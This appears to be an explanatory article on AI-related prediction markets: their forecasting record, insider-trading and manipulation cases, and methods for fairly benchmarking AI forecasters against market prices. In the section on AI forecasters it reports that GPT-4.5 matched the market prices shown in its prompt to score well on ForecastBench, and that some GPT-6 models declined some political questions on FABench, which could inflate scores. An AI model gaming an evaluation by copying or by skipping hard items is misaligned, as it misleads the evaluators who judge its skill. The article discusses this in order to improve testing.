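That 74% comes from *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025), which also reported a 65% chance that Google would lead at the end of June and a 49% chance that GPT-6 would be out by then. Anthropic led at the end of both months, according to DeFi Rate (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The table adds three prices from closer to the deadline. Kubinec doesn't name a venue for the GPT-6 price. All the other prices are from Polymarket's series on "Which company has best AI model" at the end of a month.

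| Date of price | Event | Price | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google leads at end of March | 74% | No | 0.55 |
| December 2025 | Google leads at end of June | 65% | No | 0.42 |
| December 2025 | GPT-6 released by end of June | 49% | No | 0.24 |
| Start of March 2026 | Anthropic leads at end of March | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |
| June 15, 2026 | Anthropic leads at end of June | 89.9% | Yes | 0.01 |
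| October 13, 2026 | Google leads at end of October | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

The average Brier score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. The three December prices averaged 0.40 and the three later ones 0.10. The March price is the least certain because DeFi Rate lists 54% as the opening price for both March and April.

These results don't show that traders can't forecast AI, because the expected score would still have been 0.20 if all six prices had been exactly right. Google's two losses were also linked, since Anthropic took the lead in February and kept it through both dates. If the prices of 74% and 65% were both right, Google could still miss both dates up to 26% of the time. The success of all three later favorites proves little, since there was about a one-in-three chance of it if their prices were right.

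A useful test would need many more contracts. Telling whether events priced at 70% happen 70% or 60% of the time requires a margin of error (two standard errors) of no more than ten points. That takes 84 independent results, or seven years of monthly contracts.

The 65% for June looks high in hindsight. The leader changed in about one month out of seven between August 2025 and October 2026. At that rate, a leader would stay in first place for three months 63% of the time and for six months 40% of the time. But traders in December could not have known this rate, because Google had won every month since August.

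Other misses are easy to find. In mid-August 2025, Polymarket's price for OpenAI to finish the month in first place reached 73%, but Google won. According to Kubinec, traders had also given only a 24% chance that OpenAI would drop its non-profit structure, and its restructuring caught them off guard. Writers mention such prices because they turned out wrong, so adding them to the table would bias the score.

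Some prices were doubtful from the start. In December 2025, Polymarket prices implied a 36% chance that Anthropic would be acquired by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that OpenAI would be. Kubinec thought this irrational, since few buyers could afford either company. By November 2026, traders were betting on whether Anthropic would go public at more than $1.5 trillion.

### Have forecasters been too slow?

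Surveys cover measures of AI progress that few markets cover. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 responses between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The last column here divides the change that forecasters expected by the change that occurred, so a figure below 100% means that they expected too little change.

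| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Expected change as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
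| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | over 600% |

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been good, though the survey's timing helped. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so people who answered late had less left to predict. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. The forecasts were clearly wrong only on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and that others expected labs to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

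The error on revenue was much larger. Part of it came from the starting figure, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct total would have given only $19.2 billion. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and entered the survey in December 2024, was also "much too bearish" on revenue, though "somewhat too bullish" on benchmarks.

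Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They scored about the same as those who expected such machines later, so forecasters' long-range views did not predict their accuracy over one year.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on each. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast, which was low because many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. As with the AGI contracts, the result depended on what OpenAI chose to declare.

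Forecasts of rapid progress have also been inaccurate. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that OpenAI's valuation and AI's boost to software research were behind what it had predicted. Overall, forecasters have been too slow on revenue, hacking and biological risk, about right on mathematics and research tasks, and too fast on public concern.

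Other forecasts are harder to score. In 2025, the State of AI Report, a yearly review, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on "a major leaderboard". State of AI Report (2026) counts this as correct because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web-development ranking in July. That result would not have counted for a contract on Arena's main text ranking. The prediction also had no probability attached, so its Brier score can't be calculated.

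The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the summary presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, although the question was which one would match reality best. The Institute agreed to correct this. The difference affects scoring because a scenario can be the best match even if most of its details turn out wrong.

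On Metaculus, the Brier score for resolved yes-or-no questions about AI has been about 0.21, which is only modestly better than a coin toss. Dan Schwarz, the site's former technology chief, told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that AI questions are among the hardest in forecasting and that even the best results on them are not much better than chance. He also believes that Metaculus is more accurate than the real-money markets after accounting for its harder questions, but says he can't prove it.

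### Are the prices useful?

Schwarz also wrote the Asterisk essay, which argues that prediction markets supply little information that anyone needs. He began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, removed subjects such as sport, weather and cryptocurrency prices, and judged 6,797 of the rest potentially useful. Then he looked for signs that companies, journalists or officials wanted the forecasts. He found such signs for wars and similar risks, where news organizations cite the odds and shipping companies and energy traders have an obvious use for them. Most interest-rate markets duplicated information already available from futures prices and economists. He could imagine people wanting forecasts about AI, but thought the existing contracts were too poor to help with any decision.

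His data also give less reason to expect that more betting will solve the problem. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample. The accuracy of the useful markets stopped improving in early 2025.

Crosier's temperature study is the best reply to the claim that markets produce nothing new. Weather markets, which Schwarz had filtered out as never useful, contained information that the official forecasts lacked. Crosier estimates that the improvement, about a quarter to a third of a degree, corresponds to over 100 megawatts of scheduling error on a summer day in Chicago's power grid. The study doesn't show that any grid operator uses the prices, and Schwarz's main complaint is that hardly anyone does. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* extends the complaint to forecasting in general, arguing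 that close to $100 million from effective-altruist funders has produced few concrete gains.

Astral Codex Ten, long an advocate of prediction markets, concedes that most of the trading is now gambling. Schwarz sees one benefit that doesn't depend on better prices, which is that a headline with "58%" in it forces readers to think in probabilities, as news reports seldom do. He also expects chatbots to replace markets as a source of forecasts, but his company sells AI forecasting, which gives him a stake in that prediction.

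The record on AI so far favors Schwarz. Six days before a deadline, a price of 97% for Google adds little to what a reader can learn from the leaderboard. The December 2025 prices were set far enough in advance to help a company choose a supplier, but the two on Google pointed to the wrong one. Nobody has yet shown that long-range AI markets are accurate enough to plan around, though those two prices aren't enough to show that they are inaccurate.

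Schwarz blames the questions more than the traders. He thinks a forecaster should keep changing her mind about a good question as she learns more, and he told Collier that the venues could write many more such questions without losing their bettors. A contract on AI companies' combined revenue a year ahead would be a good start by that standard. Forecasters missed that figure by nearly half in 2025, and it matters to many more people than which of two models ranks higher on Arena.

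## What do insiders and manipulation do to these prices?

A lab's employees often know when its next model will come out, because the lab picks the date. Hundreds of engineers, marketing staff, lawyers and outside testers may have to prepare for the release. The employment law firm Littler lists a tech company's app launch date among the facts that employees could bet on, and calls the number of people with access to such facts "vast". Contracts on rankings are somewhat less exposed to insider trading, because a lab's staff know how good their unreleased model is but can't be sure how Arena's users will vote on it.

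### Confirmed cases and suspicious trades

OpenAI dismissed an employee, whom it did not name, after an internal investigation found that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reported this in February 2026, citing Wired. The other suspicions about trading on AI releases are based on trading patterns rather than an employer's findings.

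The data firm Unusual Whales searched trading records for bets that looked as if they came from inside OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, it flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In 2025, 13 wallets were opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, and together they staked $309,486 on the launch date.

The 13 wallets bet on the same event, so their wins are not independent evidence of inside knowledge. If the contract cost 25 cents, all 13 would win together a quarter of the time without any inside knowledge. One person may also have owned several of them. It is suspicious that accounts with no history staked an average of about $24,000 each just before the news, but anyone who searches thousands of accounts for well-timed bets will find some that were only lucky.

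The sums were smaller when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. In the preceding week, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, and four of them made over $13,000 in total, according to The Information. The public trading records don't include the names of the accounts' owners, who may have worked at OpenAI or heard a good rumor.

A run of correct bets on separate questions is stronger evidence of insider trading. In December 2025, observers flagged a wallet for unusually accurate bets on Google search trends, according to Unchained. On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer they believe controlled the wallet, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used Google's internal data to risk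 $2,754,092 on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. One of his bets was on the most-searched person of the year.

In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges. His lawyers did not outright deny that he had made money from internal information, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). A criminal complaint now supports the observers' suspicion, but he has not been convicted, and one such case doesn't show how often similar suspicions are wrong.

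The number of possible insiders was unclear even in this case. The FBI said Spagnuolo had "elevated access", but Google said he had used "a tool available to all employees", according to ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info*. If Google is right, any employee could have looked up the answers.

The first federal insider-trading case on a prediction market had come a month earlier. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), Gannon Van Dyke spent $33,934 on Polymarket contracts linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly used classified information about the operation and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty. A third case reportedly followed in September, against an employee of the accounting firm KPMG (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly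 Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over a contract on an AI release.

### Should insiders be welcome?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed trading. He told Axios in 2025 that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo. If an employee who knows the release date buys until the price approaches $1, everyone who reads the price learns the date early. Such trades can correct large errors. Spagnuolo allegedly bet on the singer d4vd, the eventual winner, to be Google's most-searched person when the price implied a probability near zero, according to Fortune (2026).

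However, an insider makes more money if the price stays wrong while he buys. If Van Dyke held his contracts to settlement, he paid about 8 cents for each dollar he collected. Someone watching those prices as he bought would have learned very little about the raid. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that prices often failed to predict unscheduled geopolitical events even a day before the news.

Insider information also tends to arrive late. The wallets' bets on OpenAI's browser gave the public at most 40 hours' notice, which would help a rival lab more than a customer. A forecast six months ahead would help more people, but insiders can add less to it. In December 2025, OpenAI's own staff may not have known whether GPT-6 would be out by the end of June.

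Other traders pay for this information, because an insider's profit comes from the people on the other side of his trades. In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how much that risk widens the spread, in a model that economists still use. Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and a share *s* of orders comes from insiders, who buy Yes if the event will happen and sell if it won't. Everyone else buys or sells at random. A buy order is then more likely when the event is going to happen, and a professional trader who can't tell the two groups apart breaks even only by asking

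0.4(1 + *s*) / (0.4(1 + *s*) + 0.6(1 − *s*)).

The bid follows from the same formula with the signs in front of *s* reversed.

| Share of orders from insiders | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40¢ | 40¢ | 0¢ |
| 10% | 35¢ | 45¢ | 10¢ |
| 20% | 31¢ | 50¢ | 19¢ |
| 30% | 26¢ | 55¢ | 29¢ |

With 20% insiders, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that is worth 40 cents to her. If she leaves, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining traders, and the spread widens again. The case for insiders is that their presence makes each trade more informative, so a single buy order justifies raising the estimate from 40% to 50%, although people make fewer trades.

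For AI releases, insiders probably do more harm by discouraging other traders than good by improving the price. They improve the price in the last few days, but the fear of trading against them can drive people away for months beforehand, and AI contracts already have few traders. This is a judgment based on incentives, as nobody has measured how release-date prices would change if insiders stayed away.

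Employers also object to insider trading because the price can reveal their secrets. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the complaint against Spagnuolo argues that early disclosure of Google's annual search results could reduce media interest and advertising revenue. An AI lab has more to lose if a rival works out its release date from the price and launches first.

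### The rules and their enforcement

US commodity law allows some trading on private information, such as a grain company trading on what it knows about its own harvest. It is illegal to misuse information in breach of a duty to someone else, such as an employer. The CFTC sued Spagnuolo under Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and Regulation 180.1, its general ban on fraud and manipulation. It is seeking repayment of profits, fines and a trading ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026).

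A separate provision, which lawyers call the "Eddie Murphy rule", covers government secrets. It is named after the star of *Trading Places*, a film about traders who try to profit from a stolen crop report. The provision, as quoted by A&O Shearman, makes it unlawful to "steal, convert, or misappropriate" federal information that may affect the price of a swap. It could apply to an official who used confidential plans to bet on a new AI law.

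As the CFTC applies them, both provisions depend on event contracts being swaps, a question that also divides the appeals courts over sports betting. Prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic", according to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026). In November, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the exchange Novig are not swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026). Prosecutors also brought the Spagnuolo and Van Dyke cases in Manhattan. The release of a major AI model has clearer economic consequences than a football result, so prosecutors would probably find it easier to argue that an AI contract is a swap.

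Spagnuolo's lawyers say the government's definition of a swap would make a charity raffle a financial instrument. They also argue that US law doesn't apply to a foreigner in Zurich betting on a platform run by an entity apparently based in Panama, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could hardly use the argument about foreigners, and the argument about value would be harder to make for a release date. Whether the information had value could matter even if the contracts aren't swaps, because the wire-fraud charge doesn't depend on that definition.

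Kalshi bans insider trading and has its own investigators. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. Its staff search social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. For elections, they can also compare customers' names with federal lists of paid campaign workers. AI labs publish no such list, and one would not include employees' friends. 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) reports that Kalshi announced in June that it would require traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and would set up a channel for whistleblowers.

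Polymarket used to court insiders but now reports them. By late August 2026, it had referred dozens of cases to federal prosecutors, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026). After Spagnuolo's arrest, the company said its own monitoring had flagged him, according to Securities Docket's *SDNY, CFTC Charge Google Employee With Insider Trading on Polymarket*. Outsiders can examine trades on Polymarket's international site, but they see wallets instead of names. Kalshi knows who its customers are, but the public has to rely on the company to look for insider trading. In Stephanie's *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (2026), its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders. The Google case partly supports his argument, though Spagnuolo had allegedly made $1.2 million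 before his arrest.

OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Google called Spagnuolo's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies. In March 2026, Semafor reported in *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) that it had contacted more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, and found few such explicit rules.

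Some companies outside AI have since gone further. Seagate, which makes data-storage equipment, bans its employees from "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. This is easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule because the company only has to show that an employee placed a bet, not what the employee knew. A similar ban at OpenAI would still not cover an engineer who bets on Google's next model after hearing about it from a friend there.

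### Pushing a price

A manipulator may be willing to lose money to make the price wrong. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and someone wants headlines to show 20%. The sellers in a thin market offer 500 contracts at 12 cents, 1,000 at 15 and 2,000 at 20. Buying all of them costs $610, and they are worth $350 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is $260. The price stays up only until other people notice that they can sell at 20 cents. The manipulator then has to keep buying or let the price fall.

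In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated such a contest between 100 well-informed traders betting on an election and one "whale", a trader with far more money than anyone else. At each of 100 steps, ordinary traders get a noisy signal of the true level of support, update their estimates and place bets, and the price moves with net demand. The whale always values the contract at 60 cents, although its expected true value is 50. Smart and colleagues raised the whale's share of all the money in steps of ten percentage points and ran 100 simulations at each level.

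The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Well-informed traders profited from its mistake, which is the usual reason to expect manipulation not to last. Mild herding, where traders partly copy the market price, barely changed how quickly the market recovered from a distortion. When traders copied the price completely, the error shrank more slowly and the price swung back and forth. Traders who were slow to revise their own estimates also delayed the recovery.

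A simple formula explains the size of the error. According to Smart and colleagues, the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of everyone's valuations, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's logarithmic case, so

price error = whale's share of the money × (whale's valuation − true value).

A whale who has 40% of the money and values the contract 10 cents too high causes a price error of 4 cents. But a whale who acted as if the contract were worth 90 cents could move the price by 10 cents with only a quarter of the money. The 40% threshold therefore depends on the whale's bias being fairly mild, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold will vary with the settings.

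The simulation probably makes AI contracts look safer than they are. Its traders receive fresh and fairly accurate information at every step, while people betting on a model release may hear nothing reliable for weeks. The simulation also has no bid-ask spread, so correcting a small pricing error costs nothing.

Many AI contracts are also small. To hold 40% of the money in a contract, a large trader needs two-thirds as much as everyone else combined. Polymarket's contract on Google leading at the end of 2026 had drawn about $1,400 by late July. If that was roughly what the other traders had at stake, a large trader could have reached 40% with about $930. An obviously wrong price might attract more money, but only if other traders noticed it.

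A large bet isn't proof of manipulation. Smart and colleagues recount that a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket, and Trump went on to win. With AI releases, observers can also make the opposite mistake and take manipulation for insider trading. Because people now watch for new wallets that bet heavily just before a launch, a manipulator could open a few, bet the same way, and then sell to any traders who followed.

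### Changing the result

Someone who can influence the event doesn't need to fool other traders. Arena's public votes are an obvious target. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons. About 330 false votes in its favor would raise its win rate to 51.6%, roughly what separated Google's top two models on November 24, 2026. (Arena estimates all scores together, so this is only an approximation.)

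Casting those votes is hard because the voting is blind. The cheat would have to identify the model by its style or with a prompt that exposes its name. If 100 models appeared equally often, he would need about 16,500 comparisons to see that model 330 times. A program could make that many comparisons, though Arena might notice the pattern. Nobody appears to have been caught rigging votes to win one of these contracts.

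Labs can influence Arena's ranking by choosing which version of a model to enter. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, rather than the one it released for download. Meta had commercial reasons to want a high ranking, and there is no evidence that betting played a part. But a trader who predicted the leaderboard from the quality of the public model would still have been misled.

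Release dates are the easiest result for an insider to change. A manager who secretly held No on a release by August 31 could ask for another week of testing, and one who held Yes could argue that the model had been tested enough. The second case is more worrying, since the public would bear the risk of an unsafe release. The lab itself has little reason to do either to win a bet, because its revenue is billions of dollars, while open interest in Polymarket's best-model contract for June, one of the largest on AI, was $819,000. For one employee, though, even a small fraction of that could exceed a year's salary.

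An OpenAI official could in principle settle Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement with a one-sentence statement. By mid-June 2026, so little money had gone into the contract that a senior executive would have risked far more than they could win, though someone with access to the company's social media accounts might have thought the risk worth taking.

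## How can an AI forecaster be compared fairly with a market?

An AI forecaster, a system built on a language model, can give a probability for any question within minutes, whether or not anyone is betting on it. That makes it attractive for AI events, since many of the contracts have few traders. But it is hard to test whether its forecasts are as good as a market's prices, because the system may have had access to the price or even the result.

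### From question to probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Given a question such as "Will OpenAI release GPT-7 by June 30?", the system starts ten separate runs. In each run, a language model reads the question, searches the news, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. One run might begin with the dates of OpenAI's past releases and then look for reports of testing. The model then reasons through the evidence and gives a probability. In a test on 498 questions, the system's Brier score was 0.114 with this kind of search and 0.123 with none (lower is better).

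The ten runs often produce different forecasts, because one may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events happen). Averaging the forecasts reduces the error. If two runs forecast 100% and 0%, their squared errors average 0.5 whatever happens, while their average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. On the same questions, one run scored 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114.

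When Alur and colleagues had another model read all ten forecasts and produce a single forecast, the score worsened to 0.117 because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They also tried a "supervisor" that identifies where the runs disagree and searches for more information to resolve those disagreements. Its forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence. This lowered the score to 0.1125.

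The last step corrects calibration. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the system stretches them with the formula

final odds = (original odds)^√3,

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, and one of 40% becomes 33%. This is the same form as Le's correction for cautious market prices, but stronger. It lowered the average's score from 0.114 to 0.108, although it makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse.

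Similar methods work in live tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of 11 of its own analyses, 86% of the winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. Winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for other entrants. Metaculus estimates that good engineering of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

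### Training on outcomes or on prices

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model specifically to forecast. The model answers a question many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

Scoring a forecast against a single outcome is noisy. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but if a six comes up, training rewards an answer of 100% more than the correct answer. Such errors cancel out over many questions, but Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that similar events are often rare. They add that questions whose answers the model already knows are of little use for training, and that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well.

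Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how noise affects training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The training program treated each answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100 rather than 0, and showed the model only the result of the draw. In one run, the model did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers, but in another its performance was closer to that of a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

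Levy trained models on Polymarket prices for the 512 most-traded yes-or-no questions. Prices provide immediate feedback, and a model is rewarded for answering 17% when the price is 17 cents. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that the smaller model learned to imitate the market, but doesn't show that it forecast events better. A model trained this way could also learn the market's mistakes, such as overpricing longshots.

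Metaculus tried a similar approach, tuning a prompt to bring a model's answers closer to the site's community forecast. The new prompt's answers were closer than the old one's, but it did worse on live questions, averaging 2.76 points compared with 4.71. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives several possible reasons, including out-of-date community forecasts.

### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose an AI forecaster gives Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, and Polymarket's price is 60 cents. The two figures are comparable only if the system has read the contract's rules, since a forecast for Google as a company can't be compared with Kalshi's price for one Google model. When the comparison covers many questions, the system must also answer every question on which the market is scored. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang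 and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and were scored only on the rest. Under that scoring, a system could raise its score by skipping hard questions.

The forecast and the price must also come from the same moment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared market prices taken ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The later prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the earlier ones. A system compared with a ten-day-old price would get that advantage without any skill. FABench uses the price from about a minute before its cutoff, which was July 1, 2026 for its first set of questions.

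The AI forecaster should have access to the same public information as traders. Some traders will still know more, as the charges against the Google engineer suggest. If a market predicts release dates better than an AI forecaster, the reason may be a leak from the lab rather than better judgment.

Finally, the test needs a rule on whether the system may see the market price. Hiding the price tests whether the system can match traders by working from the same news, while showing it tests whether the system can improve on the market. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, favor measuring improvement on the price, because human forecasters can see it too and have a reason to beat it.

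Alur and colleagues tried both rules on questions taken from forecasting platforms and markets.

| Forecast | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |

The model without search did better when it saw the market price, but it would have done better still by repeating that price. Only the model with search added information beyond the price. Hiding the price completely is difficult because news articles often quote the odds. Alur's team and FABench both block the main prediction-market sites, but this doesn't remove the odds quoted in news articles.

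### How copying looks like skill

In this invented example, one system is given the market price and changes it by a percentage point at random. A second system forecasts from the news without access to the price.

| Event | Market | Copier | Independent system | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 89% | 70% | Yes |
| B | 70% | 71% | 90% | Yes |
| C | 40% | 39% | 20% | No |
| D | 20% | 21% | 45% | No |
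| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.086 | |

The copier appears to match or slightly beat the market, but it has no information of its own about the events and could not forecast a question that has no market. The independent system has the worst score but is more useful to someone who can already see the prices. Averaging its forecasts with the market's gives a score of 0.069, better than either alone, while averaging the copier's with the market's gives 0.074, almost the same as the market's own score. A good test should therefore report both a system's own score and what its forecasts add to the information in the price.

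Copying also happens in practice. In 2025, GPT-4.5 scored better than all other language models, including newer ones, on the market questions in ForecastBench, a live benchmark. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast, according to its slides (2025), so a model that copied the market price could get an almost perfect provisional score.

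A skilled forecaster should often agree with a good market, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the AI copied it. The best check is to run the same system on the same questions with and without showing it the price.

### Leaks from the future

The safest test is to ask the system about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results. Because that can take months or years, researchers often use a backtest. They choose a past date, limit the system to information from before it, and ask about later events whose outcomes they now know.

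A model's training data can reveal the outcome it is asked to forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model trained on text from 2022 can recall that inflation rose after a central bank's 2021 statement, instead of inferring the rise from the statement. Cleaning the test questions doesn't help, because the information is already in the model's weights, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

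Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but the date is only approximate. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and the model normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting. That may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A stricter rule is to test the model only on events after its release, but for a model released last month that leaves a month of results.

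Search is the other main source of leaks. Search engines can restrict results by date, but websites often update old pages. Paleka's team searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, in pages from January to September 2024. One page dated January mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. The order of results can also reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 returned articles on US politics, although the date had no political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

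Such leaks may not change a score much. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. When they removed every forecast that a screening model had flagged, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, the screening model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 search records.

FABench has stronger protection against leaks. At least half of its search results come from an archive of pages saved before the cutoff. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer screens the rest by date, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Searching the archive alone gave models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from the full search, so leaks can't account for most of that improvement.

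### Questions that give away the answer

The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. Suppose a researcher collects settled contracts in December 2026, including one on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030. That contract could hardly have settled so early unless the answer was Yes, so a system given the date of the test can answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. A backtest can avoid it by including only questions that would have settled by the collection date whatever the answer.

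Questions written or selected after the outcome is known can also distort the comparison. One dataset built from news reports included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right. Another backtest, Hindcast, kept only Polymarket questions for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the winning side, according to Wang and colleagues. This selection excludes many of the surprises that make forecasting hard.

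### Linked questions and small samples

The results of a benchmark with many questions may depend on only a few events. Suppose 20 questions all depend on whether one lab's next model takes first place on Arena, which has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who answers as if success were certain is equally likely to score 0 or 1, averaging 0.5, which is twice as bad. But if ten systems gamble and some choose each side, one that guessed right will top the leaderboard. Paleka's team recommends testing systems over several periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the ranking.

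Small samples are a problem even when the questions are independent. In August 2025, Alur's team tested its system on open markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system's mean squared error was 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market price. If the difference in squared error varied between markets with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.10 / √64, or 0.0125, which is larger than the 0.011 gap. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 330 independent markets, or more than 27 years of monthly contracts on the best AI model.

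Rankings of AI forecasters have the same weakness. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the leading bots in a live tournament in early 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, but the typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide. Testing more systems also increases the number that do well by luck. Dominus calculates that if 90 systems were exactly as accurate as the market, about two would appear significantly better by chance.

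### How ForecastBench tests systems live

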